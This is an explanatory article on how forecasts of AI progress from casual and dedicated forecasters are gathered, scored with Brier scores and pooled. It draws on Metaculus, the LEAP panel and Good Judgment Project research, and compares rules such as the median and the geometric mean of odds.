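# Weighting casual and dedicated forecasters when combining predictions about AI progress

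## Who forecasts AI progress, and how their forecasts are combined

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or of how likely some consequence of that ability is. No accepted formula produces such estimates, so most published figures combine the judgments of many people, from hobbyists to computer science professors. Anyone who publishes a combined figure must choose whom to ask and how to turn a few hundred or a few thousand answers into one.

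Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Around the middle of 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts. Their median date was 8 November 2030. In April and May of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel a question about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's median years as 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with some of the best scores in earlier forecasting tournaments.

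The two questions use different tests. On Metaculus, a single system must, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The institute's panel considered a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists (80% for the median expert), then forecast the year, assuming this happens. Without that assumption, the date would be even later, between 2050 and 2065. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5%, and the experts' conditional forecasts reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065.

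Wording probably does not explain the whole gap, because groups also differ on a single term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI researchers in a large survey in the fall of 2023 gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research organization Epoch AI reports that half of another group expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI describes that group, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. They answered about a year after the researchers, and a year can matter, since the researchers' own date had moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Still, the groups are so different that timing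 is unlikely to explain the full 17-year difference.

### Where the forecasts come from

Metaculus is the best-known open platform. Anyone can register, enter a probability or a spread of dates, and revise it until the question closes. The site scores forecasts once the outcome is known and ranks its users. Most questions pay nothing, but tournaments have a prize pool, which Metaculus divides by accuracy and by how much each person forecast. The main published number is the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In an example from the Metaculus guide, Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the site shows 70%. Cedar enters 20% the next day, and the figure drops to 60%. Cedar's forecast would count the same whether Cedar was a veteran or had registered that morning. Until November 2024, Metaculus also ran an aggregate that weighted users by past accuracy.

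On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if an event happens. A published price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a chance of about 30%. Traders earn the difference between the price and the payout if they are right and lose their stake if they are wrong, and those with more money can push the price further. Manifold works similarly but uses play money. Metaculus users state probabilities directly instead of trading, so it is not a prediction market.

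The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project was one of five research teams in a four-year forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began in 2011. The teams submitted daily probabilities on questions about world events, such as whether a certain leader would be out of office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without a short training in probability. Volunteers received a small payment for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before they started, so even the ordinary volunteers were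 keener than someone who makes a single forecast on a website.

After two seasons IARPA dropped the rival teams. At the end of each season the Good Judgment Project picked its most accurate forecasters, roughly the top 2%, regardless of credentials. It named them superforecasters and put them in teams with one another for the next season. Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the project, now sells superforecasters' pooled probabilities to clients, and researchers recruit superforecasters for studies of AI. Metaculus cites Tetlock's work as evidence that pooled forecasts beat intelligence analysts who had classified information. In that comparison, though, the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market and the project's from an elaborate pooling formula, so the result is partly due to the difference in pooling methods.

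The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest regular effort to collect probabilities from specific types of experts. It has answered monthly surveys since June 2025. At launch, the institute counted 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute reweights the public's answers to match the US population. It mostly publishes the median for each group, and it plans to score panelists as questions resolve.

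Some LEAP questions, including the one on AGI, have no clear outcome to score, so the Forecasting Research Institute asks panelists to predict what the panel will later say. These forecasts are easy to misread. In the first survey, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had come closest to a "rapid" scenario. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. A panelist who was sure the rapid scenario would not happen could still answer 23% if they expected about a quarter of the others to disagree.

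Surveys of AI researchers reach many more specialists but take much less of each person's time. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. In *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, Grace says the survey takes 15 minutes and pays $50. Nobody scores the answers. To estimate the HLMI date, the team fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and publishes the year in which the average reaches 50%.

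Half of the respondents name a year for a given probability and the other half name a probability for a given year, and their answers differ. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that such framing changes forecasts by ten to fifteen years for the same definition. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 survey, is also newer evidence than the 2047 figure.

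### Casual and dedicated forecasters

A casual forecaster answers a question once or rarely, spends little time on it, and has little or no scored record. A dedicated forecaster answers many questions, revises the answers as news arrives, and is scored on them. The terms describe what people do, not how much they know. A machine learning professor who fills in Grace's survey between two meetings is a casual forecaster, but becomes a dedicated one after three years of monthly LEAP surveys.

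Discussions of "expert forecasts" often fail to distinguish effort, forecasting skill and knowledge of AI. Effort is how much time forecasters spend and how much they revise their answers. Skill is the ability to turn what one knows into accurate probabilities, and it can be measured only by scoring forecasts. AI researchers have knowledge of AI that a good election forecaster may lack. The Good Judgment Project found that effort and skill tend to be correlated, but a person can easily have one of the three without the others.

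| Group | Effort | Forecasting skill | Knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in a survey | About 15 minutes, once | Unmeasured | High |
| LEAP experts | Monthly surveys | Record still short | High for AI scientists, more mixed for economists |
| Superforecasters | Many questions, over years | High, mostly on geopolitics | Varies |
| Regular Metaculus users | Many questions, with revisions | Visible in their scores | Varies |
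| One-time Metaculus visitors | One number | Unknown | Varies |

The rows are averages, and individuals differ from them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls the forecasts he made as a LEAP panelist "rushed", although he had published a long argument about AGI by 2030 a few months before. Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but defends them as rough estimates that are often better than the unstated guesses behind policy.

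### How a forecast gets its score

Forecasts are scored after a question is resolved, meaning someone declares what happened. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and they follow each question's written terms, which the site compares to a legal contract. Some questions are easy to resolve, such as "Will Brent Crude Oil top $140/barrel before May 2022?" Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annul it if events overturn one of its assumptions. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score.

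The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, o the outcome and N the number of questions. Suppose Ana gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the first happens. The squared gaps between her forecasts and the outcomes are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, so her score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.137. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, and the Metaculus Community Prediction scored 0.108 on the questions that resolved in 2021. Papers from the Good Judgment Project use an older form of the score, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so its values are twice as large.

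Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If Ana had put 0.99 on the second event, that answer would have scored 0.98 instead of 0.36. Squaring also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Ana believes that an event has probability q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

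Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. Calibration is only part of accuracy. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Checking calibration takes at least dozens of resolved questions, and no questions about AGI have resolved. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

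### Why an average beats most of the people in it

Let Ben answer Ana's three questions too, and then average their answers.

| | Event 1 (happened) | Event 2 (did not) | Event 3 (did not) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.137 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Average of Ana and Ben | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.115 |

The average does better than either Ana or Ben because Ana's bad miss was on the second event and Ben did poorly on the other two. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the spread, which is the mean squared distance of the individual forecasts from their average. Ana and Ben have a mean score of 0.143 and a spread of 0.028, so their average forecast scores 0.115. Because the spread can't be negative, a simple average never scores worse than its members do on average, though it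 may well score worse than the best of them. The equality is exact only for simple averages and squared errors, but medians usually behave in much the same way.

Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. Metaculus notes that the wisdom of crowds works only if the group doesn't lean the same way, and forecasters of AI progress sometimes have. In LEAP, Todd predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but the score had reached 94% by September. Averaging those forecasts, by any method, could not have produced a number close to 94%.

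The rule also compares the pool only with its own members, which is a weak test when some of them are careless. Suppose a third person, Carl, joins Ana and Ben but has no time and enters 50% for all three questions. The three-way average is 0.67, 0.43 and 0.40, which scores 0.153. That still beats the average member, but only because Carl has worsened the average member's score to 0.179. It is worse than Ana's or Ben's own score, and much worse than the 0.115 their average scored without him. Giving Carl less weight would undo most of the damage, if someone can tell him apart from Ana and Ben before the questions resolve.

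## Measuring effort: who counts as dedicated

Carl's 50% answers are hardest to catch before a question resolves, because he has no score yet. His behavior may still show that he is making little effort. A forecasting site can log how many questions he answers, how often he returns to them and how far he moves his numbers, even decades before a question about AGI resolves.

The best data on such signs come from the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 of its forecasters over two years and 199 questions. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 who worked alone, over all four years and 481 questions. Both papers compare each Brier score with other people's scores on the same question, so forecasters can't look more accurate just by picking easy questions. *Psychological Strategies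 for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) also counted the comments that people wrote to their teammates. In the table, a positive correlation means that people who showed more of the sign tended to be more accurate.

| Sign of effort | Correlation with accuracy | What the sign misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions answered | About zero | Whether any answer took more than a minute |
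| Forecasts per question | 0.49 | Whether news prompted the revision |
| Small revisions | 0.45 | People who start badly and need a large correction |
| Time viewing a question before answering | 0.30 | Reading and thinking away from the site |
| Comments written to teammates | 0.19 and 0.22 (two years) | People who work hard and write nothing |
| Clicks on news links | Not reported, but frequent revisers click more | Sources opened elsewhere |

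The number of questions a forecaster attempts is the easiest sign of dedication to count and the least useful. The average participant in the 2015 study attempted 121 of the 199 questions, and those who attempted more did no better. The number of forecasts per question is the strongest sign in the table, although the correlation is lower, at 0.32, among the 515 participants who worked alone.

These studies can hardly measure drop-out, which matters most for casual forecasters. All the 743 had taken part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, and all the 515 had revised forecasts on at least ten questions. The studies therefore compare fairly keen people with very keen people and leave out one-time visitors. Atanasov and colleagues got similar results when they included everyone who had tried at least two questions, but that still excludes people who enter one forecast and leave.

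Many people who sign up for a forecasting tournament may make few or no forecasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, report that 1,939 volunteers registered with their research team for IARPA's 2018 Hybrid Forecasting Competition and completed tests that took 51 minutes on average. Only 559 of them ever made a forecast, and 326 made five or more.

### What the Good Judgment Project randomized

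In the tournament's first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions, each combining a type of training with a way of working. People got a 45-minute training in probability, a training in building scenarios, or no training. They worked alone, alone but with a view of other people's forecasts, or in a team that shared articles and argued on a website. The probability training told people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the project kept only the best training and the best way of working together, and compared them with no training and working alone.

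The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores use the older form, which runs from 0 to 2.

| When people forecast | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained | Team, untrained | Team, trained | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Last week | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

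Teams helped more than training did, and training did little for people who already had a team. But training took only 45 minutes, and it improved accuracy by about 8 to 10% over the four years of the tournament.

Teamwork and training did not improve forecasts simply by making people answer more questions. Teams answered fewer questions than people working alone. In 2014 Mellers and colleagues also checked whether teams and trained people did better only because they forecast later, when questions are easier, or revised more often. Both effects remained when they controlled for the date of the first forecast and the number of forecasts per question.

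A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, disputes how to read these results. It estimates each person's underlying ability from their forecasts and finds that, after controlling for other variables, the effects of teams and training on ability mostly shrink or vanish, and in some cases reverse. Because people were randomly assigned, there is good reason to think that training and teams caused the better scores, but it is less clear that they made people better at judging probability. If trained people gained partly by choosing well which questions to answer and when, controlling for those choices would remove some of the gain. The reanalysis also finds that traits linked to such strategic answering set superforecasters apart, which makes their advantage harder to explain.

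The superforecasters in the table were selected for their performance, not randomly assigned. The project took the five best people from each of twelve first-year conditions and put these 60 in five teams of twelve. They had talent, gifted teammates and a flattering title, and no group of equally good people stayed in ordinary teams for comparison. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the chosen forecasters did not slip back towards the average in either of the next two years. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for their first-year scores, but we can't tell from this result how much of their later success came from selection and how much from the teams.

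### Frequent, small revisions

Suppose a forecaster gives an event 25%, re-enters 25% some weeks later, and then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Atanasov and colleagues count one confirmation and two revisions averaging 28 percentage points. They split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured these habits in one half and used them to predict accuracy in the other. They repeated the split 50 times.

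In the model, an untrained forecaster with average habits scores 0.36. The score improves to 0.33 for someone who makes 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7, or whose average step is 10 points instead of 20. People who often confirm their existing forecasts score slightly worse, although they also log in more. These habits are very stable. Revision frequency on one half of the questions correlated at 0.98 with revision frequency on the other half, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. A platform can therefore identify frequent revisers much sooner than it can identify accurate forecasters.

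How often forecasters revise and how far they move each time measure different things. Frequent revisers read more news on the site and knew more about politics to begin with. Their first forecasts were no more accurate than other people's, but their last ones were. People who moved in small steps did not work visibly harder. They scored higher on tests of reasoning and started closer to the truth, so they had less to correct. Forecasters who revised often and in small steps did best, with an average score of 0.292 (lower is better), against 0.432 for those who revised rarely and in large steps.

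Small revisions are a useful sign of an accurate forecaster, but advising people to make smaller ones is unlikely to help. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, last forecasts got up to 4% worse. Revisions 20 to 30% larger would have made them 0.3% better, so most people were reacting slightly too little to news. The benefit of revising more often is also limited. Once superforecasters had joined elite teams, they made 5.1 forecasts per question on average, and those who revised more often no longer reliably scored better.

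### Does effort make people accurate?

The project randomly assigned training and teams, but not how often people revised their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues suggested in 2015 that knowledgeable people may enjoy forecasting more and so spend more time on it, or that people who get absorbed in forecasting may become knowledgeable. Teammates may also push each other to spend more time and learn more.

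Part of the link between frequent revision and accuracy comes from how the tournament scored forecasts. The site carried each forecast forward every day until its owner changed it, then averaged the daily scores. Suppose Dana and Eve both give an event 60% at the start of a 90-day question. Dana never returns, while Eve moves to 90% halfway through, and the event happens. On the ordinary 0 to 1 scale, Dana's error is 0.16 every day, while Eve's averages 0.085. Eve's error is just over half of Dana's, although neither knew more than the other on the first day. This explanation fits the data from both studies, in which the benefit of frequent revision disappears when only first forecasts count.

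A question about AGI may stay open for decades, and no one is near the end of it yet. On this evidence, a forecaster who revises often probably has a date that reflects this month's news, but frequent revision is a much weaker sign that the forecaster had a good starting point.

The training experiment provides a little causal evidence. Trained people revised about 15% more often, though this difference could be chance, and in steps about 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that 17% of training's benefit came from more frequent revisions and 29% from smaller ones, but the range for the first figure includes zero. Both estimates also assume that nothing else, such as interest in politics, affects both revision and accuracy, and that assumption is disputed.

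A direct test would be to pay a random half of the forecasters, chosen separately for each question, to return to it every two weeks. If effort improves accuracy, people should do better on the questions they were paid to revisit. If dedicated forecasters do better only because able people like forecasting, the payments should make little difference. The second season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition came close to this test by paying 547 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session. But it offered all of them the same terms, so there was no unpaid group for comparison.

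Someone who only needs to decide whom to count can use a sign without knowing what causes it. Himmelstein and colleagues compared the available signs on 188 questions from the 2018 season:

- Before anyone had forecast, tests and background facts explained about 14% of the differences between people's accuracy. Education, reasoning tests and open-mindedness did most of the work, and individual correlations were around 0.2 or lower.
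- Once 20 questions had resolved, what people had done in the tournament predicted later accuracy better than any test they had taken.
- Until about 40 questions had resolved, the best predictor was the total number of forecasts a person had made, ahead of past accuracy. The model counts different questions separately, so this figure mostly reflects revisions.

The last result is the most useful for forecasting AI progress. People in these forecasting pools often have far fewer than 40 resolved questions each, and until they have more, the number of times they revise their forecasts may be a better guide to their skill than a short track record. However, the result comes from one season of volunteers forecasting geopolitics, on questions that lasted about ten weeks on average. Later sections cover weights based on scores.

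### The effort argument against open platforms

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records on public platforms. In 2022 it published an estimate of the risk from AI about ten times higher than the one on Metaculus. When readers asked why, a member replied that he gave Metaculus little weight on AI, mainly because the site rewards very shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's long report on AI risk. His second reason was that anyone can open a Metaculus account and be included in its combined forecast, whereas Samotsvety selects its members for performance.

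Because Metaculus prizes grow with the amount of forecasting as well as with accuracy, someone with ten spare hours may earn more from 60 quick answers than from two careful ones. Metaculus users also revise little. In March 2023, AI questions on the site averaged about 105 forecasters and 200 forecasts, or 1.9 forecasts per person, compared with 2.3 for all questions. That is more than ordinary Good Judgment volunteers made, but AI questions stay open for years instead of months.

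The 20% figure, however, is a guess. Nobody surveyed the forecasters, and a person can think hard about AI without reading that report. The claim about volume also fits poorly with the Good Judgment data, in which people who answered many questions were no less accurate, and superforecasters answered more than ordinary team members (95 against 61 in a year). The Samotsvety member is something of a counterexample too. He ranked tenth on a leaderboard that heavily rewards volume, and a forecaster who had competed against him said his forecasts scored about as well as the whole Metaculus crowd. That forecaster thought the Samotsvety member would have clearly beaten the crowd if he had cared less about volume, and expected a group of such people to beat it comfortably even without paying unusual attention to the questions.

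Another test is whether the combined forecast improves when weak forecasters count for less. The Metaculus Prediction weighted users by past accuracy, and it beat the plain Community Prediction only slightly over all questions, though by more on AI questions. If shallow forecasts did great damage on every topic, a good weighting rule should have gained more. But past accuracy is only a rough proxy for effort on a given question, since a strong forecaster can still put little effort into a question about AGI.

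The Samotsvety argument is therefore more convincing about revising forecasts than about the number of questions answered. Someone who answers 500 questions and revisits them may be excellent, but a 2022 forecast of the date of AGI that was never revisited is a problem for the pool, however good the forecaster's other scores are.

### Stale forecasts

A forecast is stale if the forecaster would give a different number today but hasn't updated it. When Good Judgment forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. In 2014 Mellers and colleagues attributed this to people who failed to update. A platform can discount old forecasts or remove them.

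Metaculus gives older forecasts less weight. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n, and takes the weighted median. Suppose 40 people forecast AGI for 2045 and never returned, and 20 people have recently forecast 2033. The plain median is 2045. With recency weighting, the 20 newer forecasts get about 81% of the total weight, so the median is 2033.

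The effect is even stronger on popular questions. With 1,900 standing forecasts, about as many as the AGI question has had forecasters, the newest 190 hold about 90% of the weight. The rule weights forecasts by order and ignores their dates, so if nobody forecasts for a year, the weights stay the same even though the forecasts are a year older. If a new model makes headlines and 200 casual visitors enter forecasts, they outweigh regulars who last revised a month ago. Recency weighting thus favors recent forecasts over dedicated forecasters, and after exciting news the recent forecasts may come from casual forecasters instead.

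In early 2025 Metaculus told users that they could now withdraw forecasts they did not want to keep updating. Withdrawing a forecast removes it entirely. In the Metaculus guide's example with three forecasters, the one with the middle forecast withdraws after the third day, and the Community Prediction falls from 60% to 50% without any news. One departure hardly matters among hundreds of forecasters, but a mass withdrawal by people who share a view could matter.

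Withdrawal also affects scores, because Metaculus gives points for each day a forecast stands. In the example, the event happens and Bailey ends with 10 points relative to the other forecasters. If Bailey had left the 60% in place, the last two days would have added about 8 points each. So withdrawing improves a score only if the forecast has become worse than other people's. Casual forecasters are the least likely to notice that, and many have forgotten they made a forecast.

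An automatic rule can remove forecasts that their owners have forgotten. Metaculus has one, and announced changes to it in June 2025. The cut-off for any such rule is hard to choose. If forecasts expire quickly, the pool loses people who still believe their number, and if they expire slowly, stale forecasts stay in. Metaculus also lets users reaffirm a forecast, which enters the same number again with the current date.

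Reaffirming keeps a considered forecast current, but it takes only a click. In the tournament data, people who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others, even though they logged in more. Anyone measuring the effort behind a pool should therefore count changed forecasts separately from reaffirmed ones. A long run of identical forecasts may come from someone who checks the news every week and finds nothing important, or from someone who is only clearing a notification.

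### Who chooses to work on AI forecasts

Dedicated forecasters of AI choose to spend years on the subject, and their reasons for doing so may be related to their forecasts. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 expect AGI within ten years and 800 do not. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second take up AI forecasting seriously, the dedicated forecasters will include 40 people from each. Half of them will expect AGI within ten years, compared with a fifth of the original 1,000, even though nobody has learned anything. Better data on effort cannot correct for this selection, because all 80 may be working equally hard.

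The people in Epoch AI's poll who expected HLMI by 2030 fit this story, but so would a group that had studied AI closely and learned something others had missed. Superforecasters are a useful check because the Good Judgment Project and its successors picked them mostly for their scores on world politics. In LEAP, their median year for AGI was about as late as the experts'. Neither a long record of careful forecasting nor work in the field seems to lead automatically to short timelines. But superforecasters may select themselves in the other direction, since someone who thinks AGI is close has less reason to spend years forecasting elections and ceasefires.

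Volunteers also seem to differ from other people in ways unrelated to AI. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 16% of the volunteers who forecast in the first season were women, compared with 42% of the paid participants in the second. On a current affairs quiz, 39% of the regular volunteers were overconfident, compared with 67% of the paid participants, but this is only a rough comparison because the paid participants' quiz was shorter.

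If self-selection made AI forecasters expect too much, their resolved forecasts should have predicted more progress than occurred. The evidence for this is mixed and partly old. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looks at the crowd's forecasts on 259 questions, a quarter of the way through each question's life, and finds weak, inconclusive evidence that they were too high on progress. More recently, most LEAP forecasts for FrontierMath predicted too little progress, so an enthusiast's bias towards fast progress would have made them more accurate. Being right about a benchmark does not settle who is right about AGI, but it is a reason not to discount people simply because they expected fast progress.

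Following the same people over time would better show why dedicated forecasters differ from everyone else. If they already had short timelines in their first month, self-selection probably explains much of the gap. If they began near the average and their timelines shortened as they worked, learning is a better explanation, though they may also have picked up the views of the people they talk to. Monthly surveys such as LEAP collect the answers needed for this comparison, as long as researchers also keep the early answers of panelists who quit.

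## Choosing the pooling rule

Even careful forecasters can disagree widely, and their combined forecast can depend heavily on the pooling rule. Suppose five people estimate a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The mean is 11.3%, the mean without the highest and lowest estimates is 2.2%, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.9%, and the median is 1%.

### Four rules

The arithmetic mean adds up the n forecasts and divides by n:

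mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the five people this is 56.6 / 5, or 11.3%.

The median is the middle forecast after sorting, here 1%. With an even number of forecasts, it is the average of the middle two.

The trimmed mean leaves out the k lowest and the k highest forecasts and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining forecasts) / (n − 2k)

With k = 1, the 0.1% and the 50% drop out, and the result is 6.5 / 3, or 2.2%. Trimming more from each end moves the result towards the median, which *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) describes as the most extreme form of trimming.

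The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p). A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.0526. The rule multiplies the odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O / (1 + O)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer and is easier to do by hand.

| Forecast | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
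|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00100 | −6.91 |
| 0.5% | 0.00503 | −5.29 |
| 1% | 0.01010 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 0.05263 | −2.94 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

The logarithms add up to −19.74, so their average is −3.95. The pooled odds are e^−3.95, or 0.0193, which is a probability of 1.9%. Researchers often call the arithmetic mean "linear pooling" and the geometric mean of odds "logarithmic pooling".

### Careless visitors and informed outliers

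The next table shows what happens if one of the five answers disappears or changes. The trimmed mean drops one forecast at each end.

| Rule | All five | Without the 50% | Without the 0.1% | 0.1% becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.3% | 1.65% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Median | 1% | 0.75% | 3% | 1% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.2% | 0.75% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 0.71% | 3.9% | 1.2% |

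The mean depends mostly on one person, whose 50% contributes 10 of the 11.3 percentage points. If that person is Carl, who enters 50% whenever he has no time to think, the mean is far too high. If that person is instead the only one who has inspected the machine in question, even 11.3% is probably too low, and taking the median discards the only forecast based on an inspection.

You can't tell from the numbers alone whether an outlier is mistaken or well informed. In the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that argues for the arithmetic mean, one reader imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter applies the same ten numbers to the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within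 a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million, which is absurdly low in this case.

The median and the trimmed mean suit pools in which extreme answers are usually mistakes, such as forecasts from a public website with many one-time visitors. They work as long as careless forecasters are a minority and don't all err in the same direction. The mean suits groups in which a lone high answer probably has a reason behind it.

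These differences amount to weights, even though every rule nominally counts each person once. With the mean, if one of five forecasters changes their answer by one percentage point, the pooled forecast changes by a fifth of a point. With the median, changing any answer other than the middle one has no effect unless the new answer crosses the middle. The 50% forecast could become 5.1% or 99% and the median would still be 1%.

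With the geometric mean of odds, people near 0 or 1 have the most influence. If the person at 0.1% moves to 0.2%, the pool rises from 1.89% to 2.17%. If the person at 50% moves to 50.1%, it rises by less than 0.002 points. A very small change by the first person moves the pool about 250 times as much as the same change by the second. A casual forecaster who enters 0.01% to mean "very unlikely" can therefore lower the pool by more than a dedicated one who spends a week before choosing 4% over 5%.

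A median also prevents people from showing how much they know. *Metaculus and medians* argues that a well-informed Metaculus user can't stake more on a forecast than a stranger who is guessing. Its author accepts that a median usually gives more sensible headline figures, but would like to hear from users willing to bet against everyone else.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Logarithms of odds, or log-odds, are a natural unit for evidence. When people update on evidence by Bayes' rule, they multiply the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. In logarithms, this becomes an addition:

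new log-odds = old log-odds + strength of the evidence

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains that if several people start from the same odds and then see different evidence, the average of their log-odds is the view of an imaginary person whose evidence was of average strength. Neyman also asks why anyone should average the evidence instead of adding it up, which is the argument for extremizing.

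His example has a monster under one of three beds. One expert finds nothing under the first bed and gives the beds 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The other finds nothing under the second and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Together they have nearly shown that the monster is under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 49.98%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean for each bed, rescales the results to add up to 100%, and gives the third bed 94.6%. A very low probability often means that the forecaster has evidence against that outcome, and the arithmetic mean largely discards that evidence.

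A simulation in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* supports the same idea. Its forecasters all follow the same events, but each stops at a random moment and reports the correct probability at that point. Those who stop later tend to know more and give more extreme probabilities. Averaging log-odds was more accurate than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

The main theoretical argument is a property called external Bayesianity. A rule has it if pooling first and then updating gives the same answer as updating first and then pooling. Suppose that the five people learn something ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, and their forecasts become 1%, 4.8%, 9.2%, 34% and 91%. The geometric mean of odds for these is 16%, and updating the old pool of 1.9% also gives 16%. The arithmetic mean of the new forecasts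 is 28%, while updating the old mean of 11.3% gives 56%. (The median passes this test too, because the update doesn't change the order of the five.)

The mean's failure is less damaging than it looks. The person at 50% expected this evidence more than anyone else did, so its arrival is a reason to give that person more weight, which equal weighting ignores. If everyone's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave the evidence, the 50% forecaster's weight rises from 20% to 54%, and the mean is 56% in either order.

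### The case against it

If anyone answers 0%, the product of the odds is zero and the pool is 0%, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the pool is undefined. Analysts usually replace zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. Suppose a sixth person joins the five and answers 0%. The pool is 1.2% if the analyst replaces the zero with 0.1%, and 0.37% if the analyst replaces it with one in a million. The analyst can calculate the arithmetic mean (9.4%) and the median (0.75%) without replacing the zero.

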